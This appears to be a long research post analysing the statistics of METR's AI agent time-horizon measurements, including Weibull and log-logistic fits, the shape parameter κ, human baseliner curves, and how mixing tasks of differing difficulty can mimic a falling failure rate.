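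For Claude Opus 4.6, the percentages in Barry's note imply a 50% horizon of about 11 hours 10 minutes under the unadjusted Weibull fit, compared with 11 hours 59 minutes under the log-logistic. The 80% horizons are about 68 and 70 minutes, respectively. The choice of curve therefore makes little difference within the range of METR's tasks.

The choice between a Weibull and a log-logistic curve can affect whether the estimated hazard falls throughout a task. A Weibull curve with κ below 1 has a hazard that falls from the start. The log-logistic hazard also falls throughout if β is at most 1, but with a larger β it rises first and then falls. By the conversion above, β exceeds 1 once κ is above about 0.72, which is inside Hamilton's range for the leading agents. Zhao found slopes above 1 for 15 of 32 models in TH1.0. GPT-5, with β = 1.11 and a horizon of about two hours, has a log-logistic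 hazard that rises for the first 17 minutes and then declines. For such agents, the two curves fit about equally well but imply different trends in the hazard early in the task. Whether a curve fitted across many tasks describes the risk within a single task is a separate question.

### The disagreement over 99% horizons

Because the curves differ at their ends, they give very different estimates of how long a task an agent can complete almost every time. Ord writes that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the log-logistic does. Hamilton gives ratios of 10 and 100, but lists the same success rate, 99.9%, for both. He may have meant 99% and 99.9%, or 99.9% and 99.99%.

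The formulas give some idea of what to expect. The log-logistic counterpart of the Weibull horizon formula is h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β). If the two curves have the same horizon and the same slope at the median, the Weibull horizon is shorter by these factors:

| Success rate | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 99.9% | 13 | 5.6 |
| 99.99% | 39 | 12 |

Hamilton's numbers are closer to these if he meant 99.9% and 99.99%. Ord's factor of 20 at 99% is evidence against that reading, because it is hard to reconcile with a factor of only 10 at 99.9%. Neither author's figures follow from matched slopes at typical values of κ.

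However, separate fits to real data need not have matched slopes. With κ = 0.6, a twentyfold gap at 99% would require a log-logistic slope of 1.13 instead of 0.83. Such a slope is possible, since Zhao's slopes for GPT-5 and o3 in TH1.0 were 1.11 and 1.07. For Opus 4.6, the 50% and 80% horizons implied by Barry's fits lead to 99% horizons of about 8 seconds with the Weibull and 19 seconds with the log-logistic, a factor of only 2.4. The ratio depends on κ and on how closely the two fitted curves agree on short tasks, so no single ratio describes all agents.

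The lengths are more informative than the ratio. Opus 4.6 can do half of the tasks that take a person twelve hours, yet both curves put its 99% horizon below 20 seconds. At that length the suite contains only the single-step SWAA tasks, so the estimate depends on a few failures on trivial questions. This is one reason METR does not publish 99% horizons. To estimate them well, it would need many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time, and a few faulty ones could dominate the result. Hamilton estimated that distinguishing the curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent.

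Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, and Hamilton thinks it describes how agents fail more naturally. But the survival argument for the Weibull gives no particular reason to trust its predictions for ten-second tasks. Ord also concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, which is the safer conclusion here.

### What else could lower κ

Since κ is a slope, anything that flattens the relation between success and the time a task takes humans lowers κ. Several factors are known to do this, and METR has roughly estimated the effects of some.

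A few surprising failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, for long tasks as well as short ones. This happens because maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a curve that gives a very low probability to something that happened. A single failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve gives it a probability of 0.1%, but by only 2.3 if the curve gives it 10%.

When Barry counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons corresponded to a κ of nearly 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for the actual results. This is an upper limit on the distortion from accidental failures, because some of the failures that Barry removed were surely failures of ability. Allowing instead for a 0.5% failure rate on tasks of any length raises the log-logistic slope only from about 0.60 to 0.65. METR based the 0.5% figure loosely on research into how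 often people slip up on trivial tasks. The true effect of accidental failures probably lies between these two results, but its size depends on how many of the short-task failures were accidents.

To estimate how far noise in the human times flattens the curve, Barry used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). This method adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the human times, tracks how the fitted horizons change, and extends the trend backwards to estimate the horizons without noise.

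The method is imprecise because it extrapolates to data that nobody has. For Opus 4.6, adding roughly as much noise as the times already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. On average, the correction reduced the Weibull 50% horizon by 39% and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. The ratio between the corrected horizons corresponds to a κ of about 0.66, up from 0.50.

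Opus 4.6 is an extreme case because it is so close to the end of the suite. METR found that noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 but shortened the 80% horizons of all models. METR's rough guess is that the 80% horizons should be about 20% longer, though it could not rule out anything from no change to 50% longer. For an agent with a measured κ of 0.6, making the 80% horizon 20% longer and leaving the 50% horizon unchanged raises κ to 0.66. Making it 50% longer raises κ to 0.76. κ would reach 1 only if the 80% horizon were more than twice as long as measured.

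*METR's regularization error.* Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program included a penalty on large values of β. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to keep estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. Here it was a mistake that made every curve a little too shallow. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and raised 80% horizons generally. Any κ derived from METR's older published horizons is therefore slightly too low, including the range of 0.63 to 0.82 implied by the ratios in Kwa and colleagues' original study. The error does not explain low values of κ in fits to the individual runs.

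Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks in the suite get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, which affects some agents far more than others. If an agent's horizon is in or near that range, its success rate barely changes over a fifteenfold increase in task length. A curve with one slope can't follow this plateau, so it misses the observed success rates. The six agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period, showed the largest discrepancies. For some of them, the revised 50% horizon fell outside METR's 95% interval.

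The revised curves differ from the standard one mainly on long tasks for the weakest agents, and nearly coincide with it for the strongest. The plateau therefore cannot explain a low κ in recent agents. But it makes the GPT-4-era values hard to interpret, because κ there describes an average over the plateau and the steeper parts of the curve on either side. This weakens the claim that κ has stayed the same for years, because that claim relies on comparing those agents with later ones.

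When Barry applied both the 0.5% failure allowance and the noise correction, Opus 4.6 had a log-logistic slope of about 0.87, which gives the same ratio of horizons as a Weibull κ of about 0.7. Restricting the data to METR's private tasks, which a model is less likely to have encountered in training, brings the equivalent κ to almost 0.8. Both values are well above 0.5 but still below 1, so the finding that κ is below 1 looks fairly robust for this agent, though its exact value does not. For agents near the top of Hamilton's range, with κ around 0.9, similar corrections could raise κ to 1, which means a constant hazard, or above it.

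A value that remained after all of these corrections would still describe success across different tasks. Zhao argues that it cannot show a falling hazard within any single task.

### Whether κ has stayed constant

Zhao refitted METR's data with log-logistic curves and published the reciprocal of the slope, β, for the agents with the longest horizons. Dividing β by 1.39 gives approximate values of κ, which extend Hamilton's series to newer models. The horizons also come from Zhao's fits and differ somewhat from METR's.

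| Agent | 50% horizon, TH1.1 | β, TH1.1 | Approximate κ, TH1.1 | Approximate κ, TH1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 40 min | 0.87 | 0.63 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 h 40 min | 0.95 | 0.69 | – |
| o3 | 3 h 8 min | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 h 38 min | 1.01 | 0.73 | – |
| GPT-5 | 4 h 1 min | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 54 min | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5 h 36 min | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
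| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7 h 45 min | 0.69 | 0.50 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 4 min | 0.61 | 0.44 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 h 9 min | 0.67 | 0.48 | – |

The four agents that appear in both columns all have a lower κ in the newer release. GPT-5 drops from 0.80 to 0.57, although the model did not change. Between the releases, METR added long tasks, removed or repaired faulty ones and moved its tests to different software, and any of these changes might have lowered κ. The switch to the newer release could explain why Hamilton's January range reached 0.9 while Ord, writing just after the rerun on TH1.1, saw a cluster around 0.6. Because κ depends on both the agent and the task suite, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two agents is no larger than the difference between two versions of the suite for the same agent.

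The three agents with the longest horizons have the lowest values of κ, between 0.44 and 0.50. METR added GPT-5.2 to its results on 4 February and the other two on 20 February, so none was in Hamilton's analysis. If the values are right, κ has started to fall towards the human value, and the earlier finding that κ does not depend on capability no longer holds.

One good reason to doubt this is that the conversion matches the two curves at the 50% horizon, while nearly all of METR's tasks are shorter than that for these agents. On very short tasks, the two failure rates are proportional to t^β and t^κ, so curves that match there have κ close to β, not to the β/1.39 that the conversion gives. For Opus 4.6, this puts κ between 0.44 and 0.61. Barry's Weibull fit, judging by its 50% and 80% horizons, had a κ of about 0.50. The drop from earlier agents is therefore probably smaller than it looks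 in the table.

The distortions in the previous section are also strongest for agents with horizons near the upper end of the suite's task lengths, because their slopes depend mostly on short tasks. GPT-5.2's horizon in the table is beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

A few tasks can also have a large effect. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four long, public research-engineering problems from RE-Bench. On two of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% and 25% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Leaving out all public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, and raises the κ implied by Barry's Weibull fit from about 0.50 to 0.54. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. The model seems to be especially good at optimization problems, which make up RE-Bench, so its shallow slope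 may partly reflect the kind of work METR chose for its eight-hour tasks.

Tests on held-out tasks favour a common slope. Barry found that predictions improved as he pulled each agent's slope closer to the average, and were best when all agents shared a single slope. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 models and a wider set of accuracy measures, and the common slope did better on 11 of 12. Most of the variation between agents' slopes is therefore probably noise. But these scores average over all the agents, so they could hide a real change in the newest three. Zhao gives no intervals for β that would show whether there was one.

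The evidence is compatible with a constant κ of about 0.6 in TH1.1 and also with a modest recent decline. The difference matters for predicting horizons at high success rates. METR expects these to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has done so. In a Weibull model, this follows only if κ stays fixed. If κ fell from 0.6 to 0.5 while an agent's 50% horizon became four times as long, its 99% horizon would not grow.

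## The shape fitted to human baseliners

The baseliners METR hired to time its tasks failed many of them, so humans have a success curve too. In 2025, Ord noticed that this curve falls more slowly than it would under a constant hazard. Baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate would then be 25% at three hours, about 6% at six and about 0.4% at twelve, but it was still above 20% at twelve hours. If agents scale differently from people, he wrote, this would suggest "a notable inefficiency in the current AI paradigm".

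Hamilton estimates κ at about 0.37 for humans and 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading agents, which agrees with what Ord saw. With a κ of 0.37 and a 1.5-hour horizon, the Weibull model predicts that humans succeed on 22% of twelve-hour tasks.

The human curve is flatter, so it crosses the curves of good agents. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares METR's logistic fits for humans and AI models, and finds that GPT-5 is more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours but less reliable on longer ones. GPT-5's 50% horizon was already longer than the baseliners'.

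This is compatible with Hamilton's finding that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly the same scale parameter as humans but a higher κ. For a curve with κ = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, the usual Weibull scale (the task length at which success falls to 37%) is about four hours. An agent can therefore have the same scale as humans but a longer 50% horizon if its κ is higher.

### Do people recover better from mistakes?

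Ord suggested that people might be better than agents at correcting subtasks they got wrong earlier. Hamilton thought that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, whereas agents have a higher rate of random failure throughout.

The hazard falls during a task (κ < 1) only if repair improves as the work goes on, perhaps because the person gets to know the program, or if fatal mistakes come mostly at the start, as misunderstandings do. Being consistently good at repair is not enough. Suppose a person makes one serious mistake per hour and repairs nine out of ten. Mistakes that ruin the task then arrive at a steady rate of one every ten hours, so the hazard is constant and κ = 1. Better repair would lengthen this person's horizon but leave κ at 1.

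"Rarely fail later" is also a stronger claim than the human curve supports, even if we accept the prefix assumption and read the curve as the course of a single task. With κ = 0.37 and a 1.5-hour horizon, 79% of attempts survive the first five minutes. Of those, 37% fail before the end of a 90-minute task, and 65% before the end of an eight-hour one. With κ = 0.6 and the same horizon, those failure rates would be 43% and 83%, so late failure is less common for people on this reading, but still common.

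If the explanation is right, most failed human attempts go irretrievably wrong early, and κ is low for each person separately. METR recorded its contractors' screens and voices, so researchers could check when the attempts went wrong. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings to learn how baseliners spent their time. Neither Ord nor Hamilton tested the explanation, and Ord called for further research.

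Some indirect evidence from agents counts against it. Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeating actions that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Agents had evidently become much better at responding to their mistakes. If that ability determined κ, κ should have fallen as agents improved, but Hamilton found no relation between κ and capability. The evidence is weak because the κ values of GPT-4-era agents are hard to interpret.

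### Who the baseliners were and how they failed

The human results come from two groups of people working under three sets of rules.

| | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 1 to 30 seconds | 1 minute to 30 hours | 8 hours |
| Baseliners | METR employees | Outside contractors | The same pool of contractors |
| Rules | One choice only on multiple-choice tasks | Bonuses for success and for beating others' times | Eight hours to get the best possible score, with AI tools allowed |
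| Success | The right answer | A target score | The average score of human attempts lasting 7–9 hours |

On SWAA, the employees succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. On HCAST and RE-Bench together, the contractors succeeded in 286 of 558, or 51%. An appendix to Kwa and colleagues' paper lists about 460 attempts for the same 286 successes, which would be 62%.

*Slips on very short tasks.* Most SWAA tasks take between 2 and 15 seconds. If we place the 13 failures at a typical length of five seconds and draw a Weibull line from there to 50% success at 1.5 hours, its slope is 0.37, the same as Hamilton's estimate. With about three failures instead of 13, the slope would have been 0.6, so ten wrong answers by METR's staff account for the whole difference at this end of the curve. These failures provide no evidence about error correction, because most of the tasks allowed only one selection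 and anyone who clicked on the wrong file had no chance to notice and repair the mistake.

METR also removed SWAA tasks that more than one baseliner had failed, which cut the set from 71 tasks to 66. This removed at least ten human failures and made the curve steeper. Some of the removed tasks may simply have been ambiguous.

The long end of the curve has a similar slope, about 0.3 to 0.4, but this is also partly an artefact, here of the pass marks on RE-Bench tasks. Each pass mark is the average score of people who worked on the task for about eight hours, so roughly half of such people will reach it however hard the task is. If the human curve uses the same pass marks, these tasks pull it up towards 50% at eight hours, where a κ of 0.37 predicts 28% and a κ of 0.6 predicts 15%. The contractors had access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores and therefore the pass marks.

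METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, so a task can have a measured human time above eight hours only if someone kept working past the paid time and succeeded. Ord compared human success rates at twelve hours, and others have quoted them for sixteen. These rates probably depend on very few attempts, on estimated task lengths or on the fitted curve itself.

METR counts an attempt as failed even when the contractor quit or guessed in order to move on to better-paid work. Kwa and colleagues consider the measured horizon of 1.5 hours artificially low because of this. They would have expected a horizon of about eight hours for people paid for eight hours.

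Quitting a task for better-paid work is different from submitting a wrong answer. Agents also abandon tasks, but not to earn more elsewhere. Medical researchers usually treat a patient who leaves a study as censored, meaning that the patient is known to have survived at least until then. Treating people who quit tasks the same way would overestimate human performance, because people tend to quit when they expect to fail.

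Quitting flattens the curve and lowers κ if people quit equally often on tasks of all lengths, but it makes the curve steeper and raises κ if they quit mainly on long tasks. The human attempts took 2,529 hours in total, nearly all on HCAST and RE-Bench. If the 272 failed attempts there had ended immediately, the 286 successful ones would have averaged 8.8 hours, which is longer than the paid limit. Many failed attempts must therefore have lasted for hours, which makes it more likely that people quit mainly on long tasks.

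In that case, better-motivated people would have an even lower κ. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* considers a hypothetical group that succeeds on 50% of sixteen-hour tasks, instead of the 22% on METR's human curve. If the group's results on SWAA stayed the same, the line from those results to the sixteen-hour tasks would have a slope of only about 0.27. So the poor incentives may have made the difference between people and agents look smaller than it is.

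### One curve for many people

Each AI model has its own success curve, but METR's human curve combines everyone who attempted the tasks. Ord pointed out that this alone could explain the human curve's shape. Even if every person has a constant hazard, the weaker ones start to fail on fairly short tasks and mostly the stronger ones succeed on long tasks, so the combined curve falls more slowly than an exponential. For example, suppose half of the baseliners have a half-life of 27 minutes and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. Together they succeed on 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and 22% of twelve-hour tasks, which matches the human curve at both points even though no individual's hazard falls.

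That example needs a 22-fold difference between the two groups. To see the effect of smaller differences, suppose each person has a κ of 0.6, as many agents do, and people's horizons follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the approximate κ of the combined curve.

| Typical difference from the middle person's horizon (one standard deviation) | κ of the combined curve |
|---|---|
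| None | 0.60 |
| 2.3 times | 0.55 |
| 5 times | 0.45 |
| 10 times | 0.38 |

ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower agents' horizons by a factor of 2.3. If people's horizons vary about as much as their speeds, pooling explains only a small part of the gap.

They may vary much more, though, because a person's chance of success depends on knowing the field. A security specialist may have a very short horizon on machine-learning problems. Familiarity with a particular program matters too. When METR had contractors fix some bugs and do small jobs on its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR designs its regular tasks to need little such background, so the spread on those tasks is probably smaller. A tenfold spread is possible, but nobody has shown it.

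ErnestScribbler also suggested that stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data to test this. If so, this would raise the human success rate on long tasks and lower κ further. Agents can't have this problem, because every model attempts the whole suite.

### Task lengths that depend on who succeeded

The same few human attempts determine both a task's length and the human success rate on it, whereas agents' success rates come from their own attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically has about four human attempts. Half of them fail, so the length often comes from the times of about two people who succeeded.

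Suppose two tasks are equally long, and four people would need one, two, four and eight hours to do either of them. On one task, all four finish, so its human time (the geometric mean of the successful times) is 2.8 hours and the success rate is 100%. On the other, the two slower people give up, so its human time is 1.4 hours and the success rate is 50%. The task with more failures looks half as long. Across many tasks, this flattens the human curve, because failures make tasks look shorter and successes by slow people make them look longer. The incorrect lengths also add noise to the agents' curves, but an agent's success doesn't depend on whether a person gave up.

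ErnestScribbler found in November 2026 that counting failed attempts raised agents' horizons by 28–47%. If doing so raised the human horizon by as much, it would be between 1.9 and 2.2 hours instead of 1.5.

A longer horizon doesn't imply a different shape, because κ changes only if the correction depends on task length. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of agents' horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If long tasks needed a much larger correction than short ones, the correction would have lengthened newer agents' horizons much more than older agents', and the doubling time would have changed by more. Assuming that the correction follows a power of task length, a change of less than 10% in the doubling time means that κ changes by less than about 10%. That would move 0.37 to 0.34 at the lowest, and the agents' values by the same proportion.

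Omitting failed attempts therefore probably does not create the gap through a general error in task lengths. It could still create the gap through the link between failures and task lengths in the human data, which a check on agents' doubling times would not detect.

Tasks that nobody finished are another problem. For 21 tasks, the original study used researchers' estimates, which drew on informal test runs and on similar tasks with known times. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks have guessed times more often than measured ones. These guesses can change, as when METR revised the human times of 26 tasks for TH1.1.

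A human curve that leaves out tasks nobody completed also overstates how well people do on hard tasks. Suppose four people attempt each of a set of long tasks, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success. About 41% of the tasks will have no successes, and the observed success rate on the rest will be 34% instead of 20%. Keeping the tasks nobody completed avoids this, but their position on the curve then depends on a guess.

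### How much of the gap is real

In METR's data, the human success rate falls more slowly with task length than the success rates of most agents. Ord's reading of the graph, Hamilton's Weibull fit and METR's logistic curve all show this, although they use largely the same human attempts.

The size of the gap depends on the agents. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* concludes in an addendum that Claude Opus 4.5 had effectively caught up with the human slope. This was probably premature, because a regularization error had made METR's published curves too shallow at the time. The human curve's success rates at 1.5 and 16 hours imply a log-logistic slope of about 0.53. Zhao's refits gave Opus 4.5 a slope of about 1.0 on TH1.0 and 0.80 on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.6 is much closer to humans, at 0.61. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the person who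 made the human comparison agreed that such estimates are "quite sensitive to the baselines".

For agents with a κ of about 0.5 or 0.6, pooling, slips on SWAA and the way METR sets task lengths could plausibly explain the whole gap of 0.1 to 0.2. For agents near 0.9, pooling alone could explain the gap only if people's horizons varied by a factor of about 15, so some real difference is more likely there. But noise in the data makes the agents' κ values uncertain too, and poor incentives may have made the human κ too high. No part of the gap can yet be confidently attributed to people's hazard falling faster during a task, still less to better error correction. A fairer test would be to have a few people each attempt enough tasks to fit a separate curve for each person, or to pool AI models of very different ability into one curve and see how far their κ drops.

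## How differences between tasks can imitate a falling failure rate

Pooling people of different ability can flatten the human success curve even if nobody's hazard falls. Each AI agent has its own curve, but that curve pools many tasks, and differences between them can flatten it in the same way.

Suppose an agent faces easy and hard tasks, in equal numbers at every task length. The easy tasks might use a programming language the agent is good at, and the hard ones a language it is bad at. Its hazard is constant at 0.2 per hour on easy tasks and 2 per hour on hard ones.

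| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Hard tasks' share of the successes | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.10 |
| 30 minutes | 90% | 37% | 64% | 29% | 0.72 |
| 1 hour | 82% | 14% | 48% | 14% | 0.46 |
| 2 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 3% | 0.25 |
| 4 hours | 45% | 0.03% | 22% | 0.1% | 0.20 |

An analyst who doesn't know that there are two kinds of task sees only the overall success rates. The agent succeeds on 48% of one-hour tasks, so with a constant hazard it should succeed on about 5% of four-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 22%. The analyst would calculate a hazard that starts at 1.1 per hour and drops to 0.46 after one hour and 0.20 after four, even though each task's hazard is constant.

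The pooled hazard falls because runs on hard tasks tend to fail sooner. At the start, half of all runs are on hard tasks, so the pooled hazard is 1.1, the average of 0.2 and 2. After an hour, most of the runs on hard tasks have failed, and only 14% of the surviving runs are on hard tasks. After four hours, almost all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the pooled hazard is close to 0.2.

On the double-logarithm scale, where the slope of a Weibull curve is κ, this agent's success rates have a slope of 0.78 between 15 minutes and one hour, and 0.51 between one and four hours. A Weibull fit would therefore give a κ similar to those of real agents.

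### Frailty and the Lindy effect

Demographers worked out this problem for human mortality. *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979) developed life tables for populations whose members differ in their underlying capacity for long life. It concluded that standard methods, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age. *Alternative Models for the Heterogeneity of Mortality Risks Among the Aged* (Manton, Stallard and Vaupel, 1986) describes that work's central idea as a hidden variable called frailty, which represents everything that makes one person more likely to die than another.

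In the simplest version, each person's frailty is a fixed number *z* that multiplies a common baseline hazard. Someone with a frailty of 2 has twice the baseline hazard at every age. *Unobserved population heterogeneity* (Vaupel and Missov, 2014) shows that the population's hazard at any age is then the baseline hazard multiplied by the average frailty of the people still alive. Frail people die sooner, so this average falls with age, and the population's hazard falls relative to the baseline.

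A second formula holds whether or not frailty works by multiplication:

change in the pooled hazard = average change in the individual hazards − variance of the individual hazards

Both terms on the right are calculated over the runs that have survived to that moment. In the example with two kinds of task, the average change is always zero. The variance of the hazards is 0.81 at the start, so the pooled hazard initially falls at a rate of 0.81 per hour per hour. The variance drops to 0.39 after one hour and almost to zero after four, because by then the surviving runs are nearly all of one kind. Even when the hazards of individual tasks rise, the pooled hazard still falls as long as the variance is larger than the average rate of increase.

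*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects examples in which this effect could mislead researchers. Released prisoners reoffend less often the longer they have been free. This could happen even if no individual becomes less likely to reoffend, because there may be two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant hazard. If four fifths of the prisoners are incorrigible, with a hazard of 0.06, and the rest are reformed, with a hazard of 0.01, the pooled hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 after 75 units of time.

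Selection can also hide real improvement. In the century before Vaupel and Yashin wrote, finding a given amount of oil took more and more drilling. Geologists may have become more skilled over that time, but the largest and most accessible fields tended to be discovered first, leaving harder ones for later. Vaupel and Yashin warned that assuming individuals follow the population pattern can lead to bad policy when a policy's effect depends on how individuals respond.

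Before he wrote about AI agents, Ord studied the same mathematics in *The Lindy Effect* (2023), which examines why some things can be expected to last longer the longer they have already lasted. For example, a book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. Ord showed that such things need not change as they age, whereas Nassim Taleb had explained the effect by saying that they become more robust.

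In his main example, each item has a constant hazard, but the hazards of different items are spread evenly between zero and some maximum *K*. Averaging their exponential survival curves gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

For large *t*, this is close to 1/(Kt), and the pooled hazard is close to 1/t. The pooled hazard therefore halves whenever the elapsed time doubles, even though no item's own hazard changes. Ord calls this winnowing, because the items with high hazards fail early and leave the sturdier ones behind. For example, radioactive isotopes as a group show the Lindy effect, although no single isotope does.

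The pooled hazard keeps falling in this example only because some items have hazards arbitrarily close to zero. In the example with two kinds of task, it levels off at 0.2 per hour because no task has a lower hazard. Ord also found that winnowing can outweigh hazards that rise as any power of time, but not hazards that rise exponentially, as human mortality does in old age.

Ord applied this reasoning to AI agents in a footnote to his 2025 paper on half-lives. He noted that some tasks may be easier than others per unit of time, and that averaging over them would make the hazard appear to fall even if it were constant for each task.

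In early 2026, Ord accepted from Hamilton's fits that hazards fall, but he did not discuss whether differences between tasks could explain those fits. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would lower the fitted κ for every agent, because the agents all attempted largely the same tasks.

### What a success curve can show about one task

Researchers fit Weibull and log-logistic curves to METR's data. In November 2026, Zhao showed that an agent could produce exactly any Weibull curve with κ at most 1, or any log-logistic curve with β at most 1, if the hazard were constant within each task and varied between tasks in a suitable way.

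The case β = 1 is easy to check. Suppose the hazard λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, so that higher hazards are rarer. Averaging the success rate e^(−λt) over this distribution gives 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's log-logistic curve with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of h.

For smaller values of β, Zhao's proof uses the fact that the exponential curve e^(−λt) is completely monotone, which means that the curve is positive, its slope is negative, its second derivative is positive, and the signs keep alternating through all further derivatives. Any average of these exponentials is also completely monotone. Sergei Bernstein proved the converse, that every completely monotone curve that starts at 1 is an average of exponentials. The log-logistic curve is 1/(1 + *u*) with *u* = (t/h)^β, and the Weibull curve is e^(−*u*) with *u* equal to a multiple of (t/h)^κ.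 Both are completely monotone as functions of *u*, and they remain so as functions of *t* if the exponent β or κ is at most 1, so in that case both curves are averages of exponentials.

If β is above 1, the log-logistic hazard rises at first. A mixture of constant hazards can't produce this rise, because the individual hazards don't change and their variance can only lower the pooled hazard over time.

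Zhao's second result allows the hazard to change within each task. Every task has a Weibull hazard with the same within-task shape *k*, multiplied by the task's own frailty *Z*. The frailties can follow any distribution, provided it is the same for short and long tasks. A Weibull success curve with shape κ can then come from any *k* at or above κ, but no smaller *k*. A log-logistic curve can likewise come from any *k* at or above β.

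Let *u* = (t/s)^k be the baseline cumulative hazard, where *s* is a scale. The success rate across all tasks is the average of e^(−Zu) over the frailties. To produce a Weibull curve with shape κ, this average must equal e^(−c·u^(κ/k)) for some constant *c*. If κ/k is at most 1, the positive stable distributions give exactly this average. If κ/k is above 1, no distribution does, because the required curve is flat at u = 0 and its initial slope must equal minus the average frailty. The average frailty would then have to be zero, and the agent would never fail. The proof for the log-logistic curve is the same, with a different family of distributions.

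A fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task. The table shows four possibilities that produce exactly the same success curve. The last column gives the spread in difficulty that each one requires, as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. For example, a spread of 5.5 times means a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 5.5 times as long.

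| Within-task shape *k* | Hazard when the time into the task doubles | Spread in difficulty between tasks of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls by 24% | None |
| 0.8 | Falls by 13% | 4.1 times |
| 1 | Stays the same | 5.5 times |
| 2 | Doubles | 7.7 times |

More tasks or more accurate human times would not help to choose between these four rows, because they all give the same success rate at every length. Ranadhir Ghosh makes a similar point in the documentation of HorizonKit, a statistical program for agent reliability, which Zhao cites. Ghosh says that pooling or replication, but not a better fit, can solve the problem. Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard in every task and a suitable spread of frailties. A Weibull fit to the results gave κ = 0.532, which is below Hamilton's range for the leading agents.

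METR's published horizons show whether the log-logistic version of this result applies to an agent. For a log-logistic curve, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β), so β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 easily meets this condition, with an 80% horizon of 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly at the threshold, with horizons of 15 and 59 minutes.

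An agent fails this check if its β is above 1. Surprisingly, its within-task shapes must then also be above 1 under the same model, so the hazard must rise during each task. Zhao's estimates of β exceed 1 for 15 of 32 AI models in TH1.0 but for only one of 20 in TH1.1.

This is weak evidence of rising hazards, because it depends on whether the analyst chooses the log-logistic or the Weibull curve, and neither clearly fits the data better. GPT-5 had a β of 1.11 in TH1.0, which rules out a constant hazard under the log-logistic curve. The Weibull curve with the same slope at the 50% horizon has a κ of 0.80, which allows a constant hazard or even a slowly falling one.

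The lower limit on *k* also depends on frailty having the same distribution at every task length. If longer tasks are harder per minute of human time, perhaps because they involve more difficult ideas, the success curve would be steeper than the survival curve of any one task, and *k* could be below κ. If longer tasks are easier per minute, perhaps because they contain more routine work, the success curve would be shallower. For example, if each task has a constant hazard that is 24% lower for each doubling of task length, the success curve has a κ of about 0.6, even if all tasks of equal length are equally hard.

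The lower limit is therefore conditional. The main negative result, that a low κ doesn't prove a falling hazard, is much harder to dispute because it requires only one other explanation that fits the curve equally well. Anyone inferring a falling hazard from κ would have to show that tasks of equal length differ too little to explain the low κ.

### How much tasks differ

Tasks of the same length appear to differ a great deal in difficulty. Zhao cites a February 2026 model by Jonas Moss, who reanalyzed METR's results with item-response theory. Examiners use this method to estimate both students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. Moss treated the agents as students and the tasks as questions. In the model, a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it, plus a hidden difference specific to that task. All the agents' results help to estimate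 this difference. If many agents fail a task but do well on others of the same length, it is probably hard for its length.

Moss estimated that adding one standard deviation of hidden difficulty to a task is equivalent to making it 4.7 times as long. A task two standard deviations harder than average for its length is about as hard as an average task 23 times as long. A ten-minute task that hard could be as difficult for an agent as an ordinary task of nearly four hours.

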